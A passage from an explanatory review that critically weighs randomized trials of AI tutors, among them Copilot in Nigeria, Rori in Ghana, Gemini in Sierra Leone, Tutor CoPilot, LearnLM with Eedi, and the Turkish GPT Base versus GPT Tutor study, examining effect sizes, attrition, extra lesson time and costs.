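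These figures are large mainly because the effect is divided by a small usual yearly gain. In a school system where students usually gain 0.4 SD a year, the same English effect would equal just over half a year. The division also compares different kinds of learning, because usual progress refers to general literacy, whereas the programme's test covered English topics from the same few weeks. The two-year version also counts knowledge of AI as schooling. Using the term exam instead gives about 1.3 years, or 0.8 after the correction for dropout. None of these figures means that students covered a year or two of the English syllabus in six weeks.

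De Simone and colleagues also forecast what a full school year of the programme would achieve. They estimated that each session a student attended added 0.033 SD to the whole-test score. They lowered this to 0.031 by assuming that the few students who never came would have gained nothing, and multiplied it by two sessions a week for 36 weeks:

0.031 × 72 = 2.23 SD

The paper forecasts 1.55 SD at the trial's attendance rate of 72%. By its own conversion, 2.23 SD would equal about 14 years of schooling, which is hard to believe for one year of after-school sessions.

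The forecast assumes that the seventy-second session helps as much as the first. The lottery can't test this, because it only compares students with and without a place. The evidence for a steady gain comes from comparing students who attended more or fewer of the twelve sessions, and keen students probably attended more. The team thought that the first few sessions had little or no effect. Gains can also slow down, and *How is AI Disrupting Teachers' Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?* (Adam and Lester, 2026) describes a Kenyan trial of a learning app for pre-school children in which the effect was more limited later on.

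The programme cost about $48 for each student with a place, a low price for the English effect if that effect is real. The $48 covered the staff, their training, lesson materials, internet data and wear on the computers, but not electricity or buildings. Fixed costs, mostly for developing the materials, made up 43% of the total, so repeating the programme would be cheaper.

The team's estimate that every dollar returns $161 to $260 is much less reliable. The team assumed that the gain from six weeks of tutoring raises a student's wages by 14% throughout a 40-year working life. It also had no Nigerian figures for the link between test scores and pay, so it used Kenyan ones.

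### Would extra lessons have worked as well?

The twelve 90-minute sessions gave students with a place up to 18 more hours of English than the comparison group, along with a computer, a partner and a teacher's attention. In their review for the research partnership EdTech Hub, Adam and Lester object that the comparison group had no equivalent after-school programme. Without one, it is difficult to say whether the extra time, the technology or the AI tutoring caused the gain.

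They also object that the students were volunteers. This is a lesser problem because both groups were volunteers, so the comparison between them is still fair, but it limits how far the result applies to students who didn't sign up. On earlier exams, volunteers had scored slightly higher than other students in one term and slightly lower in the next, so they were not consistently stronger.

De Simone and colleagues reply that time with a teacher is unlikely to explain the effect by itself. Human tutoring usually achieves little unless it is one-to-one or in small groups, and these teachers supervised about 30 students at a time. They attribute the gain to the combination of Copilot, prompts designed for teaching, supervision and a close fit with the curriculum, rather than to the chatbot alone. They contrast this with a Turkish trial in which students given an ordinary chatbot did worse once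 they lost access to it.

This reply is convincing against the idea that students would have gained as much from 18 hours of lectures. It is less convincing if the alternative is for pairs of students to spend those 18 hours on exercises from a good workbook, with an answer key and a teacher walking around. Such practice could plausibly raise English scores too. The authors accept that future trials need more groups to separate the effect of the extra time from that of the chatbot, including one in which teachers tutor students one-to-one without technology.

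The trial makes the right comparison for a school that would otherwise offer nothing after hours, because the extra time is part of what the school would be paying for. But a school choosing between Copilot and a workbook club learns little from the trial.

### Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp

Rori, a maths tutor in Ghana, needs only a basic phone and a slow data connection. The school network Rising Academies created Rori and tried it in 11 of its schools between February and August 2023. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports an effect of 0.36 standard deviations.

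In five of the schools, students used Rori on their own for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall. Students in the other six schools had study hall without it. Both groups took the same 35-question test at the start and the end. Rori students improved by 5.13 points on average and the others by 2.12.

Henkel and colleagues randomly assigned whole schools but analysed the results as if they had assigned the 477 students individually, which makes the trial look more precise than it is. If a tenth of the variation in students' improvement came from differences between schools, the 477 students would provide about as much information as 90 assigned individually, and the three-point gap would be only borderline statistically significant. The paper instead reports a probability below one in a thousand of seeing a gap that large by chance.

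The Rori schools also lost more students before the final test, 100 out of 336 compared with 60 out of 301, and those who left had scored lower at the start. Henkel and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their result because they compare each student's improvement rather than final scores. That holds only if the students who left would have improved as much as those who stayed. The test may also have hidden some of Rori's effect, because some older students got full marks at the start and their scores couldn't rise.

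It is also unclear how much a large language model contributed to the results. Rori took students through a set curriculum of more than 500 short lessons, each with a brief explanation and practice questions. A student who struggled got a hint and then a worked solution. Language models helped Rori interpret what students typed and chat with them about their goals and how they studied. Much of this resembles older tutoring software, so the trial is better evidence for structured practice on a phone than for open conversation with an AI. Rori has since changed, and Adam and Lester say the current version runs on Claude, Anthropic's model.

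Extra practice could explain this result too. The trial didn't lengthen the school day, but students using Rori spent an hour of study hall each week on maths, while the other students may have spent that hour on something else. Useful maths practice may still be worthwhile for schools, whatever software provides it, and Rori could cost as little as $5 per student a year.

Henkel and colleagues equate their result of 0.36 SD with about an extra year of learning by comparing the Rori students' improvement with that of the other students over the same months. The World Bank team in Nigeria counted 0.16 SD as a year of learning, which would make the Rori result worth more than two years. The students without Rori improved by about 0.26 SD between February and August, already more than the World Bank team's figure for a full year, though taking the same test twice may have helped them.

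### AI lessons in place of ordinary ones

A later trial in Sierra Leone addressed the problem of extra time more directly by replacing ordinary lessons with AI lessons. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which the company ran with Fab AI, an organisation working on technology for disadvantaged learners. It enrolled 1,763 students in 48 junior secondary maths classes at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, half of the classes were randomly assigned to use Google's chatbot, Gemini, in its Guided Learning mode, which tends to ask students questions rather than give them answers.

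From October to December 2025, teachers in these classes used Gemini in about half of their weekly maths lessons. As in Benin City, students worked in pairs, but their teachers wrote the opening prompts. Teachers introduced each topic and led a discussion afterwards. All the teachers, including those with ordinary classes, had attended the same training, and many taught both kinds of class.

Students in the Gemini classes finished 0.26 SD ahead in maths (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). That estimate adjusts for earlier scores, which is reasonable because the Gemini classes had started slightly behind. Without the adjustment, the lead was 0.22 SD and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Dropout was a much smaller problem than in Nigeria or Ghana, as more than 90% of students in both groups took the final test. Google hired an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and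 score the tests, and half of the questions covered material from outside the trial period.

The lead is close to the English effect in Benin City, although the subject, country and AI model all differed. It makes extra lesson time a less convincing explanation for the whole Nigerian gain. But extra time may also have contributed to the lead in this trial. Four maths periods a week add up to 24 hours over eight weeks, and some classes logged more than double the 12 hours Google had requested. Those classes must have used Gemini in nearly every maths lesson or in additional time. The effect of Gemini also can't be separated from that of the teachers' lesson planning, the work in pairs or the excitement of using new devices. Google describes the teachers' contribution as essential.

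Google gives a higher figure, 0.38 SD, for the 69% of students who completed the 12 hours. This figure estimates the effect of using Gemini, and it is too high if students who completed fewer than 12 hours also learned something from it.

Unlike the World Bank team, Google analysed the conversations, using another AI model to classify them. About 76% of Gemini's messages asked guiding questions and only 2% gave a direct solution. Conversations in which students mainly wanted answers accounted for a quarter of all messages in the first week, but 5% over the whole trial. Gemini therefore seems to have worked largely as its designers intended.

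The average combines very different results for the two grades. Grade 8 students gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 students did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so the grade 7 estimate is uncertain, but the result gives schools little reason to expect younger students to benefit as much.

Stronger students gained more, as they had in Benin City. The effect grew by about 0.2 SD for each SD that a student was ahead in maths at the start. Google's researchers want the tutor to help students who start behind the most, and they suspect that weak reading, low motivation and unfamiliarity with computers get in the way. In this trial, however, students' initial English reading scores made no clear difference to how much they gained.

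## Do students learn more when AI assists their human tutor?

In the Harvard, Nigerian, Ghanaian and Sierra Leonean trials, students wrote to the AI and read its replies themselves. In two other trials, a human tutor used the AI to help teach the student. Tutors in an American trial could ask an AI for suggestions during a lesson. In a British trial, the AI drafted the messages and an expert tutor checked each one before the student saw it. Both trials compared tutors with AI support to tutors without it. The comparison students were already getting one-to-one tutoring, so any gain from the AI came on top of the benefit of tutoring, and large gains were unlikely.

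### Three suggestions at the press of a button

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of an AI assistant of the same name that only the tutor sees. The trial ran from 27 March to 17 May 2024 in nine schools in a large southern US district. The tutors taught maths by typed chat for a company called FEV Tutor and had worked there for just under two years on average. Their students were in grades 3 to 6 and had scored below grade level on the previous spring's state test.

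The researchers built the tool because FEV's tutors often responded to a mistake with a stock phrase such as "Please try again", or gave the student the answer. A tutor who wants help presses a button in the tutoring window. The software collects the lesson topic and the ten most recent messages, replaces the student's and tutor's names with placeholders, and sends the text to OpenAI's GPT-4. Tutors in early tests preferred suggestions based on more of the conversation, but the researchers kept the limit at ten messages because sending more text exposes more of what a child has said.

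The instructions to GPT-4 come from Bridge, a method the same group had developed by recording how experienced teachers reasoned aloud about students' mistakes. Each request to the model specifies a teaching strategy, such as simplifying the question, correcting a small slip or offering a similar problem. The tool first shows three suggested replies, each based on a different strategy. The tutor can edit a reply, ask for a new version, choose from seven other strategies or ignore the suggestions. Wang and colleagues let tutors choose the strategy partly because language models tend to repeat the same few.

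Suppose a student gets 26 for 52 − 38 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The tool might suggest that the tutor ask how the student handled the ones column, have the student try 12 − 8 first, or point out that 8 is more than 2. A tutor who knows that this student gets discouraged easily might choose the simpler problem and add a friendly word.

### One extra pass in every 25 sessions

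Wang and colleagues randomly assigned tutors, rather than students, to have the AI tool or not. Of the 783 tutors who taught in the trial, 388 had the tool and 395 did not. FEV's platform matched students with available tutors almost at random, so the same student could have a tutor with the tool in one session and a tutor without it in the next. The 1,013 students had 4,136 sessions, or about four each.

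Near the end of a session, students took an "exit ticket", a short test on the day's topic during which the tutor could not help. They had to pass it to move on to the next lesson. Students passed in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor did not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was about 1 to 7 percentage points.

These pass rates count students who never reached the test as not passing. Slightly more students reached the test when their tutors had the tool (86% against 84%), and more of those who took it passed (76% against 73%). About a third of the four-point gain therefore comes from more students reaching the test, and the difference in how many reached it could be due to chance.

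Students take the exit ticket without help, and those who keep failing it fall behind in the course. But like the Harvard tests, it covers a single topic that students studied minutes earlier.

The main analysis also slightly overstates the certainty of the result. It treats sessions as related only if they involve the same student and tutor, although a good tutor presumably helps all of their students. When Wang and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between tutors and between students, they estimated a gain of 3.7 points, with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 6.8, which narrowly excludes zero.

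Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) reported larger numbers in the first version of the paper, with 900 tutors and 1,800 students. They counted the tutors originally assigned and the students the district had identified for the study, while the 2025 figures count only those who took part in at least one session. Both versions analyse the same 4,136 sessions and report the same four-point gain.

### From having the tool to using it

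Nobody reminded the tutors to use Tutor CoPilot, and most of the time they didn't. They used it in 599 of the 2,014 sessions in which they had access, or 29.7%. Four tutors in the comparison group also used it in six sessions, because FEV had given them access by mistake. Dividing the effect of access by the difference in use gives the effect of using the tool:

effect of use = 4.0 / (0.297 − 0.003) ≈ 14 percentage points

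Wang and colleagues describe this as a rise in the pass rate from 62% to 76%. The 14-point gain is a reasonable estimate, though the interval is wide (about 4 to 24 points). The 76% is more doubtful, because 62% is the pass rate across all comparison sessions, and tutors may have asked the tool for help mainly when a student was struggling. If only 50% of those students would have passed without the tool, a 14-point gain would bring them to 64%.

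The calculation also assumes that access made no difference in sessions where the tutor didn't press the button. But tutors with the tool had extra training, in which they studied real mistakes alongside expert-style replies and practised in pairs. They may also have remembered good suggestions and reused them later. If the training and remembered suggestions together raised the pass rate by one point in every session, use of the tool would account for only the other three points, and its effect in sessions where tutors used it would be about 10 points. The researchers expect any effect of training and remembered suggestions to be small, since all the tutors had already had similar training in responding to mistakes.

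### Did weaker tutors gain more?

Before the trial, FEV rated its tutors by observing a sample of their sessions. Among students of the lowest-rated third of tutors, 65% passed when their tutor had the tool and 56% when the tutor did not. For the least experienced third, the figures were 68% and 61%. In both groups, students whose tutors had the tool did at least as well as students of higher-rated or more experienced tutors who worked without it.

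We would expect this if the tool supplies expertise that better tutors already have. But the evidence that students of weaker tutors gained more is thinner than the nine-point figure makes it seem. Only the gain for students of low-rated tutors is clearly above zero, which doesn't establish that it differs from the gain for students of high-rated tutors. When Wang and colleagues estimated the difference directly, it was about six points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. A company with many new tutors has some reason to expect more from such a tool than a company with veterans, but not to count on nine points.

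### A few more questions, a little less praise

To find out how the tutors' teaching changed, the researchers trained a program to recognise seven common tutoring moves and ran it on about 241,000 tutor messages. Tutors with the tool asked students to explain their thinking about 10% more often, a rise from roughly 3.0 to 3.3 in every hundred messages. They gave generic encouragement such as "That's a good try!" about 10% less often. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, a summary from a Stanford research initiative, wrongly reports the increase in requests to explain as 10 percentage points.

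With about 58 tutor messages in an average session, that comes to one extra request every six sessions. In 100 sessions there would be about 17 extra requests and four extra passes, so for the requests to explain the whole gain, one in four would have had to turn a failure into a pass. That seems too much to expect of a single question, and more of the gain probably came from changes the program was not designed to detect, such as the clearer explanations that tutors mentioned in interviews.

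The 2024 version also reported that tutors with the tool gave away the answer less often. In the 2025 version's main analysis, which accounts for repeated sessions between the same student and tutor, this difference is not distinguishable from zero. In every analysis, tutors with the tool asked students to explain more often and gave less generic praise.

### A small gain on a year-end test

Wang and colleagues originally planned to judge the tool by MAP, a standardized end-of-year maths test. They switched to exit tickets because students had too little exposure to the tool and moved between tutors with and without it. They still checked the MAP scores of 895 students and found no effect. Students who had all their sessions with tool-equipped tutors scored 0.004 SD lower than those who had no such sessions, with an interval of about −0.10 to 0.09.

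This null result is almost uninformative, because no teaching aid could be expected to change a year-end score after so little use. Tutors used the tool in 599 sessions for 1,013 students, an average of less than one session per student.

The researchers instead made a rough estimate of what a full year would achieve. FEV recommended at least 30 sessions a year, and in the previous school year, each additional exit ticket that a student passed had gone along with a MAP score 0.02 SD higher:

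30 sessions × 0.04 extra passes × 0.02 SD = 0.024 SD

If tutors used the tool in every session, the 14-point effect would give a gain of 0.084 SD. Both figures may be too high, because students who pass many exit tickets probably also attend more often and work harder, and the tool may not change their attendance or effort. Even if 0.024 SD is not too high, it is about a seventh of the 0.16 SD that large American tutoring programmes achieve on standardized tests. A trial would need about 16,000 students to detect an effect of 0.024 SD.

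The tool was also very cheap. The AI model cost $1,419.66 for 388 tutors over the two months, according to *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials. That is about $20 per tutor per year, compared with thousands of dollars for a year of professional coaching. The figure excludes the cost of building the software and training tutors, and it would rise if tutors used the tool more. Even a very small gain could justify the price for a company that already employs the tutors.

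FEV evidently thought so, because it added Tutor CoPilot to all its sessions after the trial. (Rose Wang, the paper's first author, had worked part-time for the company to build the tool into its platform.) But J-PAL reports that FEV was no longer active by January 2025. Other companies, including the British maths platform Eedi, have since adapted the idea.

### An expert checks every draft

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial in which the AI had a much larger part in the conversation. The trial used LearnLM, Google's model tuned for teaching, and ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025. It included 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools that already used Eedi for an hour a week.

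Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option matches a common misconception. For example, a student who answers that 2³ is 6 has probably multiplied 2 by 3. Students who got the first question of a unit wrong received help on the platform and then tried the same question again. Those who were still wrong had two tries at a similar question. Students then moved on to the next unit, which built on the one before.

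The team randomly assigned each student to one kind of help for the whole trial, either written hints (91 students) or live chats with a tutor (74 students). Each time a student in the chat group started a chat, the platform randomly decided whether the tutor would write the messages alone or LearnLM would draft them. The team could therefore compare hints with tutoring, and also compare LearnLM with human tutors on the same students.

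All 17 tutors were qualified teachers and switched between the two kinds of chat during the same day. In LearnLM chats, tutors approved, edited or replaced each draft, and had to be willing to send the final message as their own. LearnLM's prompt included the question, the student's wrong answer and the likely misconception, along with instructions to ask one short guiding question at a time and not to give the answer. Students knew that tutors might use AI during the trial, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of chat.

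The table shows how often students succeeded after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| Outcome | Written hints | Human tutor alone | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The second try is an easy test, since the student has just discussed that question with a tutor and can rule out one wrong option. The first question of the next unit is a better test because it covers a new topic and students answered it before getting any help with it. Students who had needed no help in the previous unit got it right 69.0% of the time, so those who had chatted with LearnLM had nearly caught up.

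The team calls this outcome knowledge transfer and treats it as a sign of durable learning. "Transfer" is a fair term, although the new topic built directly on the old one. But the analysis includes only students who reached the next unit on the same day, so it doesn't show that the learning lasted beyond that day.

### Why the 5.5-point lead is not settled

Students were 5.5 percentage points more likely to answer the first question of the next unit correctly after a LearnLM chat than after a chat with an unassisted human tutor. The analysis was Bayesian, so if its model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true difference lies between −1.4 and 12.4 points, and a 93.6% chance that LearnLM chats worked better.

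Those odds are good, but they fall short of the roughly 97.5% that a conventional test would require to call the difference statistically significant. LearnLM was only 1.8 and 0.4 points ahead on the other two outcomes, and the largest of several differences in a small trial is often partly luck. Those two outcomes did leave less room to improve, since human tutors already succeeded more than 90% of the time. The tutors were also experienced teachers, whom AI suggestions should help least if the pattern in the Tutor CoPilot trial is real.

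The comparison counted only chats after which the student answered a question in the next unit on the same day. That was about 75% of chats with human tutors and 70% of chats with LearnLM. LearnLM chats also lasted longer on average, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026), a reprint of an article from the education news site The 74. Some slower students may therefore have run out of time before the next unit and been left out of the comparison, which would slightly inflate LearnLM's results. The extra time might also explain part of LearnLM's lead, because students who spent longer discussing one topic may have been better prepared for the next.

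Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, told The 74 that the key was detailed information about what each student had studied and struggled with over the previous 20 weeks. She may be right, but the trial did not test a version of LearnLM without this information. The team's published sample instructions include the student's year group and a predicted quiz score, but no list of past difficulties.

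Tutoring's advantage over hints is more certain for the second try than for the next topic. On the next topic, students with human tutors were 4.6 points ahead of those given hints, but that interval also includes zero. Students with LearnLM were 10.1 points ahead of those given hints, with an interval of 4.6 to 15.4. The team counted the help as a hint if a student cancelled a chat before the first message arrived. Students who cancel are probably less keen to learn, so this may have made hints look less effective than they are. This matters less when comparing LearnLM with human tutors, because students couldn't know which they would get.

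Eedi said in the title of its press release that AI tutoring with human oversight "outperforms" human-only support. It was more careful in its newsletter, where it called the trial a small first study and not definitive proof.

Over a longer period, a tutor that keeps asking questions might teach students to check their own reasoning, or it might wear out their patience. The trial could not test either possibility, because students in the tutoring group had some chats with LearnLM and some with human tutors. The tutors also worked both with LearnLM and alone, and three of the five interviewed said its drafts had given them ideas for their own teaching. If they used those ideas when working alone, the trial understates what LearnLM contributed.

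### What the human check added

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged. Counting drafts in which tutors changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji, raises the share to 76.4%. The trial never tested LearnLM on its own, and an approval rate for single messages is weak evidence of how well it would handle whole conversations. Stanford SCALE nevertheless concludes from such figures that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own".

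An average chat had about eight LearnLM drafts. If each had a 74.4% chance of approval, independently of the others, the chance that all eight went out unchanged would be:

0.744⁸ ≈ 0.09

On that assumption, tutors made edits in about nine out of ten chats. Edits probably clustered in difficult conversations, so the true share is lower, but a large part of the LearnLM chats must have included some human writing.

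About 44% of the tutors' edits adjusted the pace, typically because LearnLM kept asking for reasons after a student had found the right answer. One tutor recalled students getting frustrated and losing all interest in the question, and some might have given up without these edits. Liu and colleagues found the same excessive guidance in educators' chatbots, but here a teacher was present to stop it. Another third of the edits made a message clearer or corrected its content, and about a fifth changed its tone.

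The team reports that LearnLM's drafts contained no harmful messages and only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. In one of them, LearnLM asked a student to confirm that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor changed the number to 3. However, tutors looked for errors by reviewing only the 926 drafts they had edited or replaced. The 0.1% is therefore a minimum, because it leaves out any error that a tutor overlooked and approved the first time. The rate is still low for a model that newer ones have since surpassed.

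Checking also takes time, which limits the savings. After the trial, the team ran a small simulation in which some tutors played students and others handled as many chats as they could. Working alone, a tutor managed 2.3 chats at once, each lasting 3.9 minutes. With LearnLM, a tutor managed 3.5 chats at once, but each took 5.1 minutes:

chats per hour = chats at once × 60 / minutes per chat

That gives about 35 chats an hour for a tutor alone and 41 with LearnLM. The estimated cost per chat fell from £1.00 to £0.86, of which the AI accounted for less than half a penny. Almost all of the rest is the tutor's pay, so the cost would fall much further only if tutors did much less checking. KION reports, in another reprint from The 74, that Groot has suggested using AI as a "front line" tutor, with humans stepping in only when a conversation goes wrong. That arrangement could serve far more students,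 but schools can't tell from the 2025 result whether it would teach them as well.

### Larger trials in 2026

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second trial in April 2026 that corrects several weaknesses of the first. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the trial's public registration, describes a plan for about 1,200 students at ten UK schools. Each student stays in one of four groups throughout, so the trial can measure cumulative effects. One group gets Eedi's standard written and video material, and another gets human tutors working alone. The other two get LLM tutors, one of which receives only the current question and misconception, while the other also receives the student's history. Comparing the two LLM groups will test Groot's explanation directly.

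The main outcome is STAR Maths, a standardized test that Eedi did not write. The trial may be too small to detect a modest gain on it. Eedi Labs calculated a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two AI groups. The group with human tutors is smaller, so the comparison between AI and human tutoring is even less precise. The trial also does not test unsupervised AI, because human tutors again review every message.

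More students took part than planned, 1,525 in total according to *Launched*, Eedi's post from the start of the trial. In that post, Eedi promised results in summer 2026, but it does not appear to have published any by early December.

A still larger trial is under way in UK state schools and will run until June 2027. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a planned sample of about 236 classes and 5,900 students, with a particular focus on students from low-income families. The main outcome is again STAR Maths. The trial tests the whole Eedi platform, including emails advising teachers, so it won't isolate the effect of the AI conversations. Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* describes plans for an American trial with at least 500 students.

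*AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, a new study by the exam board and publisher Cambridge University Press & Assessment, reports that teaching maths with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

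## Does the teaching design cause the gains?

The tutors at Harvard and in Benin City followed careful teaching instructions, and their designers credited those instructions with much of the gains. Neither trial could test this, because both compared students who used the tutor with students who used no AI.

To isolate the design, researchers need to randomize students between two versions of a tutor that differ only in the feature they want to test. A group without AI is still useful, since it shows whether the better version beats ordinary study or only beats a bad chatbot. With all three groups, the total effect splits into two parts:

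designed tutor − no AI = (plain chatbot − no AI) + (designed tutor − plain chatbot)

The last bracket is the effect of the design. If the plain chatbot harms learning, this effect can be large even when the total is zero. A trial in Turkey produced almost exactly this result.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two chatbots on nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in autumn 2023. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025, and an early version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details.

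Each session began with a teacher reviewing a topic and solving examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems. The control group used notes and a textbook, and the other two groups had laptops with a chatbot running on GPT-4. Finally, all students put everything away and took an exam alone, in which every problem closely resembled one they had practised. Sessions were the same length for all three groups, so extra lesson time can't explain the results here, though it might in Benin City.

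The school had already filled its ordinary classes at random. The researchers assigned each class to one condition for all four sessions, left the honours classes out of the main analysis, and accounted for similarities among students in the same class.

One chatbot, GPT Base, worked much like ChatGPT. Its instructions contained the current problem and a request to tutor the student through it while following the student's instructions carefully. The other, GPT Tutor, had much longer instructions, which included teachers' material for each problem: the solution, the mistakes they expected and advice on how to respond to them. It had to ask for the student's own work first and begin with small hints, and it could never give the full solution.

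In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Tutor's instructions contained the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the steps leading to it. GPT Tutor was instructed to ask students who had made no progress what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and to warn students who gave the slope as 2 that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope.

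The table gives average marks out of 100. For the chatbot groups, it adds the estimated effect to the control group's average.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127%, but its students did about as well on the exam as those who had used a textbook. The teaching design added 5.0 points to exam marks, which offset nearly all of the 5.4 points lost from having a plain chatbot and left GPT Tutor with a total effect of −0.4 points.

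The GPT Tutor result is precise enough to make a gain as large as that of ordinary human tutoring very unlikely, at least after sessions like these. The estimated effect is about −0.01 standard deviations of the control group's marks, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.08. But the control students also practised the same problems, straight after a teacher's review and with their notes in front of them.

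The size of the harm is uncertain because it depends on the analysis. The 17% figure comes from one that adjusts for students' earlier grades, their teachers and the graders. In the simpler comparison that the researchers registered in advance, GPT Base students scored 3.5 points (about 11%) below the control group, and GPT Tutor students scored 2.8 points above GPT Base students. In both analyses, GPT Base did harm and GPT Tutor students showed no detectable difference from the control group.

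### The evidence that students copied

GPT Base could have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods or by doing their work for them. The first explanation is plausible, because GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base to solve each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies and made an arithmetic error in 8%.

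If GPT Base's wrong methods had misled students, those students should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems GPT Base usually got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this, although the wrong methods did lower marks during practice.

The AI's arithmetic slips lowered students' marks by about as much as its wrong methods did, which also suggests that students were writing down answers without checking them. High-school students can usually spot an arithmetic mistake if they read the working, so slips should have lowered their marks less.

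Students' messages support the same conclusion. Students most often asked GPT Base for the answer, which they did in 31% of their first messages about a problem. Many other first messages pasted in the question, which the chatbot already had. By the fourth session, 62% of first messages still did one or the other. Students using GPT Tutor, by then, most often began with an attempted answer, presumably because they had learned that asking for the solution didn't work.

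The students also had a reason to copy, since practice marks counted towards their grades. In a school that gave no credit for practice, students might copy less and perhaps suffer less harm.

None of this fully separates the two explanations. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways at once, because it knew the correct solutions and it withheld them. The published estimates allow a rough division of the harm, in exam points, into what would remain if GPT Base never made a mistake and what its two kinds of error added:

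−3.5 − (2.9 × 0.42) − (9.9 × 0.08) ≈ −5.5

On these figures, an error-free chatbot would still have caused nearly two thirds of the harm. But none of the three terms is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, so errors may have mattered more or less than this estimate suggests. Copying is the better-supported explanation, but others are possible.

In the same analysis, GPT Base raised practice marks by about 36 points on problems it always got right, as much as GPT Tutor did. So GPT Tutor's big lead in practice came mostly from having the correct answers, not from teaching better. Current models rarely get problems like these wrong, so a plain chatbot would probably now produce practice marks as high as GPT Tutor's, and a teacher could not tell from those marks alone which class was learning.

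A plain chatbot doesn't always harm learning. In Contractor and Reyes's study, Middlebury College undergraduates who had used one scored higher on tests taken without AI. They used it mainly to explain difficult concepts, and few had it draft their answers. They were also older, and were writing an essay rather than solving problems with a single answer to copy.

### Better homework, same exams

Refusing to give answers may not be enough to help students on an exam. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, tested GPTutor in an undergraduate discrete mathematics course, where students learn to write proofs. GPTutor has two tools. One is a chatbot that asks questions and gives partial hints. The other reviews a proof the student has drafted, highlights the weak passages and comments on them, but does not hold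 a conversation.

All 155 volunteers got access to both tools, and the researchers randomized only the timing. 77 students got access after the first midterm exam and the other 78 after the second. While only the early group had access, its homework scores were 2.7 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.1), after adjusting for earlier homework. Once everyone had access, the difference was no longer detectable.

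On the second midterm, which students took without AI, the early group scored 2.3 points lower. That difference could easily be due to chance, but any benefit was probably small, since the interval calculated from the published figures runs from roughly −5.4 to 0.7 points. The third midterm showed no clear difference either, but by then both groups had the tools, so the comparison tested only the effect of having them longer.

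Random assignment lets these comparisons show the effect of offering GPTutor early, even though students were free to use other resources for homework. Chen and colleagues are too modest when they call even these comparisons associations because of that freedom. The other resources only change what early access is compared with, since some students in the late group may have used ChatGPT while they waited.

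The chatbot seems to have followed its instructions. Two people checked 80 sessions and agreed that it had withheld the answer in every one, although some students kept asking for it. So the gap between homework and exams can't be explained by the chatbot handing out solutions. Students could revise a proof after feedback on homework, but on the exam they had to find the argument and its flaws alone.

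The comparison in the paper's subtitle, between the chatbot and the proof review, was not randomized. Every student had both tools and chose how much to use each. Heavier use of the chatbot between the second and third midterms went along with lower scores on the third, by about three points for every hundred messages. There was no such link for the proof review. Writing a draft first may protect learning, but it is equally possible that students who were already lost turned to the chatbot because they had no draft to submit.

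The researchers adjusted for the previous exam and for students' confidence in their own ability. This helps but can't account for everything that makes a student struggle. They accept that the chatbot may not have caused the lower scores. To find out, they would need to give some students only the chatbot and others only the proof review.

A small study at the University of Tehran has a similar weakness. In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) trained some students to ask a chatbot for reasons and hints before answers, without changing the chatbot itself. The trained students asked better questions. But the researchers balanced the groups by hand instead of randomizing them, and only 37 students remained in the final analysis. They also moved four students between groups based on how they had actually used the chatbot. The "guided" group then did better on quizzes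 taken without AI, which the researchers call a promising pattern, but students who ask good questions may have done well anyway.

### Changing the problems instead of the conversation

Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, who co-authored the Turkish trial, later helped lead a trial that gave every student the same chatbot and varied what they practised. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this second trial, which took place in a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei in 2025. A draft of the paper appeared in March 2026.

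Students watched recorded lectures and solved about 15 practice problems in each of ten modules. All could get help from a GPT-4o tutor, which had the solutions but was instructed not to reveal them. Half of the students, chosen at random, got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

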